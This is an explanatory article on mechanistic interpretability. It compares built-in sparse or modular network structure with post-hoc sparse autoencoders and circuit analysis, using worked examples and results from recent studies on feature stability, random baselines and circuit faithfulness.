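# Built-in modular and sparse structure in neural networks, compared with sparse autoencoders and circuit analysis

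## Why the parts of a network are hard to read, and two ways to get readable ones

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network turns inputs into outputs, down to the individual numbers and operations inside it. Researchers need parts they can examine one at a time, but an ordinary network doesn't come with such parts because of how it stores information. There are two broad ways to get them. The first is built-in structure, in which designers choose an architecture or training procedure that forces the network to form separate modules or use few connections. The second is post-hoc decomposition, in which researchers leave the trained network unchanged and fit a separate tool that splits its activations or weights into simpler pieces.

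### Inside a transformer

A neural network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, sums the results and applies a simple nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The resulting numbers are activations, and each position in the list is a neuron. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the outputs fit the training data, without assigning a role to any particular neuron. In an ordinary, or dense, model, nearly all the weights are nonzero and the network uses all of them on every input.

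Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running list of numbers that the model keeps for each token position. Each layer then does two things. Its attention heads bring in information from other positions, and its MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a block of ordinary neurons, processes each position separately. Neither overwrites the stream. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update as a sum:

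stream after a layer = stream before it + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP

The vector at any depth is therefore the embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added, which is why Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, compare the residual stream to a shared memory. Because the contributions are added together, an investigator can isolate what one head or one MLP contributed, but this doesn't show what the contribution means.

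There is no reason to expect each coordinate of the residual stream to mean one thing. Someone could rotate all the coordinates, undo the rotation in the weights that follow, and have exactly the same model with different numbers in every coordinate. MLP neurons are more likely to have individual meanings, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which encourages meanings to line up with neurons during training. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) calls this a privileged basis and warns that it doesn't guarantee that they will line up.

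Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in its activations. Larger parts of the architecture are also hard to interpret. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, describes attention heads that are also polysemantic and representations that seem to span several layers, which makes a single layer an awkward unit of study.

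### Three features in two dimensions

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more than n features in a space of n dimensions. Such a space has at most n directions at right angles to one another, so some of the features' directions must overlap.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a layer with two neurons must store three features, whose strengths are never negative. The layer gives each feature a vector of length 1, with the three vectors 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To store an input, the layer multiplies the vector of each feature present by that feature's strength and adds the results. To read a feature back, the next layer takes the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's vector. Each feature's vector has a dot product of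 1 with itself and −0.5 with each of the other two, so any other features present also affect the reading, which researchers call interference.

| Features present, at strength 1 | Stored vector | Readings of features 1, 2, 3 | Readings after a ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
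| none | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is present, the ReLU removes the interference and recovery is exact. When two are present, each is recovered at half strength. When all three are present, their vectors cancel, so no decoder can distinguish this input from the empty one. The first neuron's activation rises with feature 1 and falls with features 2 and 3. The second neuron is unaffected by feature 1 and moves in opposite directions for the other two. Each neuron therefore responds to a mixture of features, even though each feature has its own direction.

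Sharing dimensions among features helps a network as long as the features seldom occur together. Shi and colleagues calculate the expected squared error for two features stored as opposite directions on a single axis, each present with probability p. If the axis represents one feature and the network ignores the other, the error is p. If both share the axis, errors arise only when both are present, and the expected error is 2p². Sharing therefore gives a lower error whenever p is below one half, and for features present 1% of the time its error is one-fiftieth as large.

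Small networks learn these arrangements in training. Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks to represent five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, as a pentagon. Language models represent many people and things that each appear less than once in a million tokens, so there is good reason to expect heavy superposition in them.

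Superposition is still a hypothesis for large models, and polysemantic neurons do not prove it. If two features each align with one neuron, rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features. The directions are still at right angles, so no information is lost. Barez and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and others in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though the features did not outnumber the neurons. A training method could therefore remove superposition and still leave polysemantic neurons.

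### What "sparse" can refer to

In the triangle example, sparsity is a property of the data, because each feature is absent from most inputs. The word "sparse" has three other meanings when it describes the network itself, and researchers do not always specify which one they mean.

Activation sparsity means that few units are active on a given input. Weight sparsity means that most connections have a weight of zero, whatever the input. Expert sparsity means that only a few of a layer's many sub-networks, called experts, run on each token. It is found in mixture-of-experts models, where a routing step picks the experts for each token.

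Weight sparsity, activation sparsity and expert sparsity can each occur without the others. A mixture-of-experts model can have almost no zero weights, because each expert may be dense and the model saves computation only by not running most of them. A network with 99% of its weights at zero can still have every neuron active on every input. An ordinary ReLU layer with no zero weights can output mostly zeros on a given input. The three kinds also help a reader in different ways. Activation sparsity shortens the list of units to explain for one input, and weight sparsity shortens the list of connections to trace into and out of a neuron. Expert sparsity identifies which block ran, but the inside of that block may be as hard to interpret as before.

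Expert sparsity should nonetheless reduce superposition, according to one argument. A dense model runs every neuron on every input, so using one neuron for several rare features saves computation. Elhage and colleagues point out that neurons specific to German don't need to run on French text. A model that runs only one in k of its neurons can have roughly k times as many for the same computation, which reduces the pressure to share neurons between features. In 2022 this was a prediction from toy models and had not yet been confirmed in real mixture-of-experts models.

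### Structural and functional modularity

"Modular" has a similar ambiguity. Structural modularity is how cleanly the graph of weights splits into groups with few connections between them. A standard measure, Q, compares the number of connections within groups with the number expected if the connections were shuffled at random while keeping each neuron's total. Functional modularity is how far different tasks or functions rely on different parts of the network. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) says that a system shows some functional specialisation if a function consistently recruits only one sub-component, and that a system in which this is very pronounced might count as modular.

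In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) tested whether structural modularity leads to functional specialization. They built a network with two densely connected groups of 100 neurons, each of which received a different handwritten digit. The network had to return one of the two digits, depending on whether they had the same parity, so the groups needed to exchange only a single bit, odd or even. They varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the groups, from one connection in each direction to all 10,000. In this design, the modularity Q equals ½(1 − p)/(1 + p), which is 0 when all the connections are present and approaches 0.5 as p approaches 0.

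They then measured specialisation in three ways. They retrained a small readout on each group to see which digit it could identify; they searched for the 5% of weights that best recognised one digit and counted how many lay in each group; and they checked how much a group's activity stayed the same when only the other group's digit changed. All three measures rose with Q, but at Q = 0.35, which by the formula still leaves about 18% of the possible cross-connections in place, the groups showed little or no specialisation. On two of the measures, specialisation began to rise only above Q = 0.49, with fewer than 1% of the cross-connections left. The networks were tiny and the task was easy, so these thresholds may not carry over to anything larger. The result still shows that a network's graph can have clear modules even when its functions are spread across them.

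Parts of a network can also do separate jobs without forming modules in the weights. A neuron whose activation is zero sends nothing along its connections. If one group of neurons is active only on French text and another only on German, the two groups do separate jobs even when weights connect every neuron in one to every neuron in the other, so that a map of the weights would show no modules.

### Changing the model, or fitting a tool to it

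Elhage and colleagues set out both strategies in 2022, along with a hybrid in which designers first reduce superposition and then decode what remains.

Built-in structure is attractive because its units are native units, the neurons or channels that the model computes with, so understanding one of them means understanding a piece of the model. However, building in this structure may make the model less capable. In the toy networks, a penalty on the size of the hidden activations was enough to remove superposition, but it raised the loss (the error that training minimises). Elhage and colleagues expected a large drop in performance in real models with a fixed number of neurons, because superposition lets a network behave like a much bigger one.

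Superposition can also move somewhere else. Barez and colleagues describe this happening with SoLU, an activation function that makes strongly active neurons suppress the others in their layer. More neurons had a single recognisable meaning, but the suppressed neurons still carried many features at low strength, and a later step that rescales the whole vector could amplify those features again. This is one reason for using constraints that apply throughout the network, such as training a transformer with most of its weights at zero.

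Post-hoc decomposition avoids all this by leaving the model unchanged. Its best-known tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few active entries in a large dictionary. In the triangle example, a successful one would have an entry for each of the three directions. But nobody knows in advance how many features there are, so the size of the dictionary is a guess. The autoencoder must also handle whatever superposition the model learned, since the model was not trained to make decoding easier. Scale is another difficulty. Elhage and colleagues pictured a table of millions of neurons by billions of tokens, which the autoencoder might have to expand a thousandfold.

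A more basic problem is that a method that looks for sparse directions will return sparse directions, so some of the order in the result may come from the method rather than the model. Shi and colleagues report work by Korznikov and others in which sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. High scores on those evaluations are therefore weak evidence that a sparse autoencoder has found the model's own features.

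### Readable, faithful, affordable

Claims that a method "makes a network interpretable" often fail to separate three questions: whether a person can describe what a part of the network does, whether that description matches what the model computes, and how much making the part readable reduced performance or increased compute.

The usual way to test a description of a unit is to show a person or another language model the inputs that activate the unit, ask for a label, and check whether the label predicts the unit's activity on new inputs. A label can score very well on this test even if the network never uses the feature it describes. Barez and colleagues complain of a gap between understandability and faithfulness. They say researchers show that their explanations make sense to people but give less attention to whether they fit the mechanism, which rewards explanations for being persuasive.

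Testing the match requires an intervention, and the basic one is ablation. The experimenter replaces a unit's activation with zero, its average or its value on a different input, lets the rest of the network run as usual, and records how the output changes. If the behaviour gets worse, the unit was necessary for it. In the opposite experiment, the experimenter ablates everything outside a chosen set of parts, and the set was sufficient if the behaviour remains.

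Ablation can mislead in two ways. Removing a part that matters may change little, because a second pathway may do the same job. And if removing a part does cause damage, that doesn't confirm the part's label. In the triangle example, setting the first neuron to zero wipes out feature 1 but also cuts the readings of features 2 and 3 from 1 to 0.75. An experimenter who had labelled that neuron "feature 1" and tested only that feature would wrongly take its loss as confirmation of the label.

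Building structure into a network during training reduces the model's capability or increases the compute needed to train it. Barez and colleagues note that weight-sparse training currently takes substantially more compute than ordinary training. A post-hoc tool leaves the original model's performance unchanged but needs its own training run. It also reconstructs the activations imperfectly, so a model that runs on the reconstruction usually predicts somewhat worse than the original.

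## Sparse autoencoders: finding features after training

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) turns each of a trained model's activation vectors into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. If the method works, each number in the list tracks one feature, and the original vector is a weighted sum of a few feature directions.

### Encoding and decoding

Researchers first choose a site in the model, often the residual stream after one layer. They run a large amount of text through the model and save the activation vector x at each token. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, for example, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 500 million tokens of web text to train SAEs on single layers of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Each SAE took about 12 hours to train on one GPU.

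An SAE has an encoder and a decoder:

f = g(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder subtracts a fixed offset b_pre from the activations x, multiplies by a weight matrix, adds a bias b_enc and applies a function g, such as the ReLU. The entries of the result, f, are the latents. The decoder multiplies each latent by its own direction, a column of W_dec, and sums the results to get x̂, a reconstruction of x. Some versions leave out b_pre, including the one in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025). This doesn't change what the encoder can compute, because subtracting b_pre before the multiplication has the same effect as adjusting b_enc.

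Training minimises a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, grows with the total activity of the m latents, and λ sets its weight relative to the reconstruction error. An SAE usually has far more latents than x has dimensions, so without the penalty it could reconstruct x exactly in infinitely many ways, most of them meaningless.

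The L1 penalty also makes the latents' values too small. Suppose x lies exactly along one decoder direction at strength 1, and the matching latent has the value a. The loss is (1 − a)² + λa, which is lowest at a = 1 − λ/2. With λ at 0.2, the best value is 0.9, so the SAE understates a feature that it has identified correctly. Halving a latent's value and doubling the length of its decoder direction would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. To prevent this, the usual training procedure fixes every decoder direction at length 1.

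TopK SAEs drop the penalty and instead keep the k largest latents on each input, setting the rest to zero. This gives exact control over sparsity, but a simple token gets as many latents as a complicated one. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some inputs can use more latents than others. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent and sets activations below it to zero.

A trained SAE can be summarized by the width of its dictionary (the number of latents), the average number of latents active per token, and the reconstruction error. Leask and colleagues trained SAEs of several widths on GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model whose residual stream has 768 numbers. Doubling the width from 768 to 1,536 latents cut the mean squared error from 2.72 to 2.22, while the average number of active latents rose from about 35 to 40. They also measured how well the model predicted text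 when it ran on the reconstructions. On a scale where 0 means no better than zeroing the layer and 1 means no damage, the score rose from 0.915 to 0.942.

### The triangle example in an SAE

The two-neuron layer from the previous section stores its three features along d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose an SAE with three latents, a ReLU and zero biases has learned exactly these directions for both its encoder and its decoder.

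| Features present, at strength 1 | Stored vector x | Latents f | Reconstruction x̂ | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | (0.25, 0.43) | 0.25 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |

The latents equal the readings after a ReLU in the earlier table, so the SAE recovers a single feature exactly, but its reconstruction of features 1 and 2 together has the right direction and half the correct length. The encoder causes this error, because latent values of 1, 1 and 0 would decode to exactly the right vector. No other choice of encoder weights would fix every case. Latent 1 would have to equal 1 whenever feature 1 was present, with or without feature 2 or feature 3, so its weights would have to be orthogonal to both d₂ and d₃. In two dimensions, only zero weights meet that condition, and a latent with zero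 weights couldn't respond to feature 1 either.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a critical survey of 138 studies, describes the same problem in general terms. A single encoder used for every input can do worse than searching for the best sparse code for each input separately.

In the last row, the error is zero even though the SAE has missed all three features. Low error is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features. Korznikov and colleagues confirmed this on a larger scale, using artificial activations generated from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct width and the correct number of active latents. When some features were common and others very rare, as in real text, four SAE designs each explained 71% of the variance in the data.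 TopK recovered 43% of the true directions, while the other three designs recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent directions.

These figures depend heavily on the set-up. When every feature was equally common, the same TopK design recovered 99.9% of the directions. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite another synthetic experiment, by Chen and others, in which TopK's recovery fell from 98.4% to 23.4% when k rose from 20 to 50. In a real model, nobody knows the true features or how many are active, so researchers can't choose k by measuring how many true features it recovers.

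### Putting names to latents

The latents come without names, and there are too many for people to label by hand, so researchers use a language model to describe them. Korznikov and colleagues took 200 random latents from each SAE. For each latent, they gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 of the passages that activated it most strongly and asked for a short description. A separate instance of GPT-4o-mini then used the description to predict whether each of 100 test passages activated the latent. Half of them did, so chance is 0.5, and the latent's score is the share of correct predictions. In a variant called fuzzing, individual tokens in the passages are marked, and the model judges whether the latent is active on the marked tokens.

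This test can be too easy. The label "sport" could score highly for a latent that responds only to rugby if the passages that don't activate the latent are random text, because few of them would mention any sport. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend harder negative examples, such as passages about football. They also separate descriptions of what activates a latent from descriptions of how the latent changes the model's output.

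### What an SAE can and can't show

An SAE gives researchers a list of candidate features, a record of the text on which each is active, and a way to change one of them and observe the effect. To make such a change, an experimenter picks new latent values f′, decodes the difference and adds it to the original activations:

x′ = x + W_dec(f′ − f)

This formula keeps the error term, e = x − x̂, which is the part of x that the SAE failed to reconstruct. If the experimenter inserted only the edited reconstruction, any change in the output would reflect both the edit and the loss of the error term.

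The error term can also contain part of the feature under study. In the triangle example with features 1 and 2 present, latent 1 has a value of 0.5. Setting it to zero with the formula above removes half of feature 1 and leaves the other half in the error term. An experimenter who saw only a small change in the output might conclude that feature 1 hardly matters, even though half of it was still present.

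A successful edit doesn't prove that the model normally uses the feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample by Makelov and others that can be simplified to two coordinates. The first tracks a concept but has no effect on later layers, and the second affects the output but is zero on every normal input. An experimenter takes an input at (1, 0) and copies its component along the diagonal direction, which mixes the two coordinates, into an input at (0, 0). The result is (0.5, 0.5). The edit changes the output only by making the second coordinate nonzero, which never happens on normal inputs, so it can wrongly suggest that the model uses the concept.

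An SAE trained on one layer also doesn't show how earlier layers computed a feature or what later layers do with it. Transcoders and circuits built from latents, covered in the next section, address these questions.

The dictionary may also reflect the SAE method more than the model, as the previous section noted. If it reflects the model's features, training a second SAE, or a larger one, should give much the same features, and an SAE trained on an untrained network should look clearly worse. Researchers have tested all three predictions.

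### Different seeds, different dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Both SAEs had about 32,000 latents and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They differed only in the random seed that set their starting weights. Because latents have no fixed order, Paulo and Belrose used a matching algorithm to pair each latent in one SAE with one in the other, maximizing the average cosine similarity of the pairs. They counted a latent as shared if matching on encoder weights and matching on decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

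The two SAEs shared only 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, the figure was 30%. Extra runs kept adding new latents, though slowly. With nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. Many unmatched latents were still easy to describe. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. The latent it was paired with in the other SAE was a poor match, active on fragments of words.

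These results seem to conflict with *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), which reported that training was robust across two seeds. Paulo and Belrose attribute the difference to size and design, since the earlier SAEs had fewer latents and used ReLU with an L1 penalty. In their tests, L1 training gave more overlap than TopK, and wider dictionaries gave less overlap. The lower overlap in wider dictionaries is some evidence against the hope that larger SAEs will converge on the model's true features.

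Instability matters most for uses of SAEs that need a complete list of a model's features. Some researchers have hoped to make such a list and then check a property of the whole list, for example that the model never lies. But a single training run evidently leaves out features that another run would find.

More recent work suggests that the unmatched latents are less arbitrary than they look. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent, they estimated the chance that another run would contain a close match. The average was about 0.75, but most latents recurred in almost every run or in almost none.

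Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable latents from the reconstruction harmed both the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. They removed more unstable latents because those were active less often. The two groups also tended to respond to different things. Automated descriptions of unstable latents mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable latents, whose descriptions more often concerned phrases and grammatical constructions.

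Individual unstable latents rarely reappeared in other runs, but together they spanned similar directions each time. This resembles the rotated coordinates in the previous section, where many sets of axes describe the same space equally well. On this account, two runs can find the same region of the activation space and divide it differently, so the region may be a real property of the model even if an individual latent within it isn't.

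To make SAEs more stable, Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and used the ones most likely to recur to initialize a new SAE. After brief tuning, the new SAE was more stable than an ordinary one and reconstructed activations nearly as well. This makes results easier to reproduce, but a bias of the training method would also recur, and Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that recurrence doesn't validate a latent's supposed meaning.

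### Larger dictionaries split and combine features

Dictionary width affects what an SAE finds. When researchers widen an SAE, one broad latent often splits into several narrow ones. Leask and colleagues cite a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, that a larger SAE replaced with separate latents for letters, digits and encoded plain text. They tested whether a larger SAE only adds detail, in which case researchers could choose a width by how much detail they want.

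Their technique, stitching, inserts a latent from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE already represented that information and now counts it twice. Low cosine similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE predicted fairly well that a latent would improve the reconstruction. By that measure, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one GPT-2 SAE had no close counterpart in an SAE with 768 latents, so small SAEs leave some features out entirely as well as blending others together. One of the 657 responded to the phrase "make sure". On text where it was active, the smaller SAE's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, about twice the rise in the larger SAE's error.

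A different defect of larger SAEs is that they combine features. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE could describe any coloured shape using six latents, with two active at a time. If it instead had nine latents, one for each pairing such as "blue square", only one would need to be active. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the nine, even though the model may compute colour and shape separately.

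The same thing can happen in the triangle example. If the SAE gets three more latents, one for each pair of features, and a TopK rule that keeps only the largest latent, it reconstructs each individual feature and each pair exactly. It has lower error and is sparser than the SAE with only the three true directions, but half of its latents stand for combinations of features.

To look for combinations in a real model, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" described 49,152 directions with 2,304 latents, using about four for each. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E. To check such breakdowns, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of the parts and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared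 with 20% for guessing.

That is good evidence that many latents can be divided further, but it doesn't establish that the parts are basic units. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and it is itself an SAE, so its training also favors sparse solutions. Leask and colleagues don't claim to have found the basic units, and they advise choosing an SAE width to suit the task.

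Specific latents can also keep general ones from activating. Paulo and Belrose describe a case, known as feature absorption, in which a latent for words beginning with L doesn't activate on "lion" because a separate "lion" latent does. A latent's inactivity is therefore poor evidence that the model isn't representing the feature named in its label.

### Scores on networks that have learned nothing

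If an SAE's scores reflect what a model has learned, they should be lower for a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on the ordinary models, on the same models before training, and on versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They also ran a harsher control in which each token received a new random vector every time it appeared. For each SAE, they sampled 100 latents and scored their descriptions by fuzzing.

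In many settings the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones, and only the harsher control scored at chance. The gap between trained and random networks narrowed as the models grew.

One latent from an untrained network suggests an explanation. It was active on the word "trainers" in passages about tennis coaches, simulators for medical training and running shoes, so it responds to the word regardless of its meaning. A random network can support latents like this because it gives each token a consistent vector, and the harsher control removes that consistency. Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens activate each latent. The number grew in later layers of trained models, as one would expect if those layers held more abstract features, but not in random models. SAEs on trained models therefore seem to find something extra that the standard description score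 doesn't capture.

Korznikov and colleagues, mentioned in the previous section, ran a similar control on the SAE itself. Using a trained model, they kept parts of the SAE at or near their random starting values. In the version that did best, each decoder direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. These SAEs scored 0.87 on automated descriptions, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. Classifiers that had to recognise a concept from a single latent scored 0.69 with the constrained SAEs and 0.72 with the fully trained ones. On a test of editing facts, such as changing which country the model places Paris in without changing the language spoken there, the constrained SAEs scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72.

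These results do not show that random directions do as well as learned ones, because the SAEs had plenty of room to learn. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach 0.6 with any target at right angles to that point, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. With the decoder completely frozen, the explained variance dropped from 0.85 to 0.58 and the editing score fell to around 0.6.

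The single-latent classification test is harder to defend, because an SAE with a completely frozen decoder scored 0.70 at one sparsity setting, the same as the fully trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any concept by chance. They present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict on SAEs, and Heap and colleagues draw a similarly limited conclusion. Both groups recommend routinely reporting random baselines.

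### Against simpler tools

SAEs could be useful even if their latents aren't the model's own units. Researchers test this by comparing SAEs with methods that need less compute, usually on probing or steering tasks.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the text, such as its sentiment, from a model's activations. Its input can be the raw activations or SAE latents. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), by Kantamneni and others, compared the two. As Lamsiyah and colleagues summarise it, probes that pooled SAE latents across a whole text seemed to have an advantage, which shrank when the raw-activation probes could also pool across the text. Gallifant and others reported more favourable results for SAE classifiers on Gemma models, but their baseline used only the activations at the last token. Pooling can't explain the whole disagreement, since both studies looked at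 it, but the choice of baseline clearly explains some of it.

Steering means changing a model's behaviour by editing its activations as it runs. A simple method takes the average activations on text with some property, subtracts the average on text without it, and adds the difference to the residual stream. Gurgurov and others used this method to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer in a chosen language. It scored 84.5 on a combined measure of language and relevance, while a version based on SAE latents scored 42.3. The two methods acted on different layers (20 and 25), so Lamsiyah and colleagues say the result favours the simple procedure as a whole but doesn't show that the SAE caused the gap.

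Steering with SAEs can also impair unrelated abilities, as O'Brien and others found when they permanently amplified latents linked to refusal. One response is Dynamic SAE Guardrails, a method from Muhamed and others for suppressing unwanted knowledge. It first classifies the input and edits the latents only if the classifier flags it. This avoids many unnecessary edits, but some or all of the gain may come from the classifier. A simple steering direction used with the same classifier might do as well.

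Peng and others (2025) accept the baseline results but argue that SAEs are useful for a different goal, discovering concepts that nobody has specified in advance. A probe needs labelled examples, so a researcher can only build one for a property they have already thought of. An SAE provides thousands of candidates without labels, and a researcher can reuse the same dictionary for many questions. Missing or unstable latents do less harm here, because the researcher can test each promising candidate separately and doesn't need a complete list.

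Lamsiyah and colleagues give similar practical advice. They recommend starting with a well-tuned probe when the target is known, trying simple activation directions before using an SAE to control outputs, and turning to an SAE when a broad, reusable set of features would help. To isolate the dictionary's own contribution to steering, they propose an experiment that combines both SAE latents and simple directions with the same selection rules and the same always-on or conditional controls, giving every combination equal amounts of labeled data and tuning.

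## Circuit analysis: finding the parts behind one behaviour

An SAE lists the features at one site in a model, while circuit analysis tries to find the parts that produce one behaviour and the connections between them. A circuit is a small subset of the model's nodes and edges. The nodes can be attention heads, whole MLP blocks, single neurons or SAE latents, and an edge is the influence of one node on another. Researchers can run the same procedure on a dense model and on one with built-in sparsity, so circuit size on a given task is one of the few measures that apply to both.

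### From a pair of prompts to a circuit

The procedure starts with a behaviour and a pair of prompts that differ only in what matters for it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses subject-verb agreement. A model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents", and "is" to "are" after "The parent". Harder prompts put a second noun between the subject and its verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like", which should be followed by "does" rather than "do". The behaviour is then measured by the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the correct verb form minus its score for the wrong one.

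Next, the researcher chooses the units and measures how much each one contributes. The direct method is activation patching. The researcher saves one unit's activation while running the model on "The parent", then runs the model on "The parents" with the saved value in place of the unit's own. If the logit difference falls, the unit carried information about number. The comparison measures only the effect of what differs between the two prompts.

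Patching takes a separate run for every unit, which is too slow for hundreds of thousands of neurons. Researchers therefore estimate all the effects together from a gradient, the rate at which the logit difference changes as a unit's activation changes:

estimated effect = (activation on the original prompt − activation on the contrasting prompt) × gradient

The gradient-based estimate of a patching effect can be badly wrong where the network is nonlinear. Suppose a neuron's activation v is 2 on the original prompt and 0 on the contrasting one, and it adds ReLU(v − 1) to the logit difference. Patching would show an effect of 1. The gradient at v = 2 is 1, which gives an estimate of 2, and the gradient at v = 0 is 0, which gives an estimate of 0. The average gradient between 0 and 2 is 0.5, which gives the correct estimate of 1. This method is called integrated gradients, and Arora and colleagues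 needed ten backward passes to approximate the average.

Relevance patching (RelP) needs one backward pass. It holds the attention weights, the normalisation layers' scaling factors and the ratio of each activation function's output to its input at their values for the current input. This makes the network nearly linear, so its gradients are easy to use. In most recent models, though, an MLP neuron's activation is a product of two numbers, u and v, that both depend on the input. Multiplying each number by its gradient and adding the results gives uv + vu, twice the true value, so RelP halves the gradient there. RelP uses the simplified network only to rank the units, and the later tests use the original model.

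### Sufficient, necessary, and compared with what

The researcher keeps the k highest-ranked units as the circuit and ablates all the others. If m is the average logit difference on new prompts, the usual score is:

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with every unit ablated) / (m for the full model − m with every unit ablated)

Ablating everything outside the circuit tests whether the circuit is sufficient, and the resulting score is called faithfulness. Ablating only the circuit tests whether it is necessary, and the same formula then gives a score called completeness. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, confusingly, a completeness of 0. Suppose the logit difference between the right and wrong verbs is 5 in the full model and 1 with every unit ablated. A circuit that reaches 4.6 alone has a faithfulness of (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9. If the model without that circuit reaches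 only 1.4, the completeness is (1.4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.1. Faithfulness can exceed 1, because some of the ablated units may have been pushing the model towards the wrong verb.

Faithfulness in this formula is narrower than the match between an explanation and the model's computation, because it measures only one output on one kind of prompt. A circuit can score 1 even if nobody knows what any of its units does.

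The score also depends on what replaces the ablated activations. A neuron with an activation near 5 on every prompt carries no information about number, but later layers may depend on the constant it supplies. Setting the neuron to zero removes that constant and makes the neuron look important, whereas setting it to its mean changes almost nothing. But the mean can be a value that later layers never normally receive, such as 5 from a neuron that is at 0 on half the prompts and 10 on the rest. Using the value from the contrasting prompt avoids both problems but needs paired prompts, which are hard to write for most real text. Two studies that use different replacement values can therefore report different circuit sizes for the same behaviour in the same model.

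### Neurons and SAE latents as the units

Researchers have usually built fine-grained circuits from SAE latents because they assumed that neurons are too polysemantic to give small circuits. Arora and colleagues tested this assumption on Llama 3.1 8B with four kinds of agreement sentence. For each kind, they ranked the units on 300 pairs of prompts and scored the circuits on 40 other pairs, using mean ablation. The SAEs came from Llama Scope, a public collection, and had eight times as many latents as activation dimensions. A circuit of SAE latents could also include the SAE's error term as a node.

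Much of the apparent advantage of SAEs arose because earlier comparisons used the coordinates of the MLP's output as the baseline. Those coordinates have no special status, because a final weight matrix has already mixed the neurons. Using the neurons' activations from before that matrix instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller at the same quality. SAE latents still had a small lead with integrated gradients, but the lead disappeared with RelP, and about 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness.

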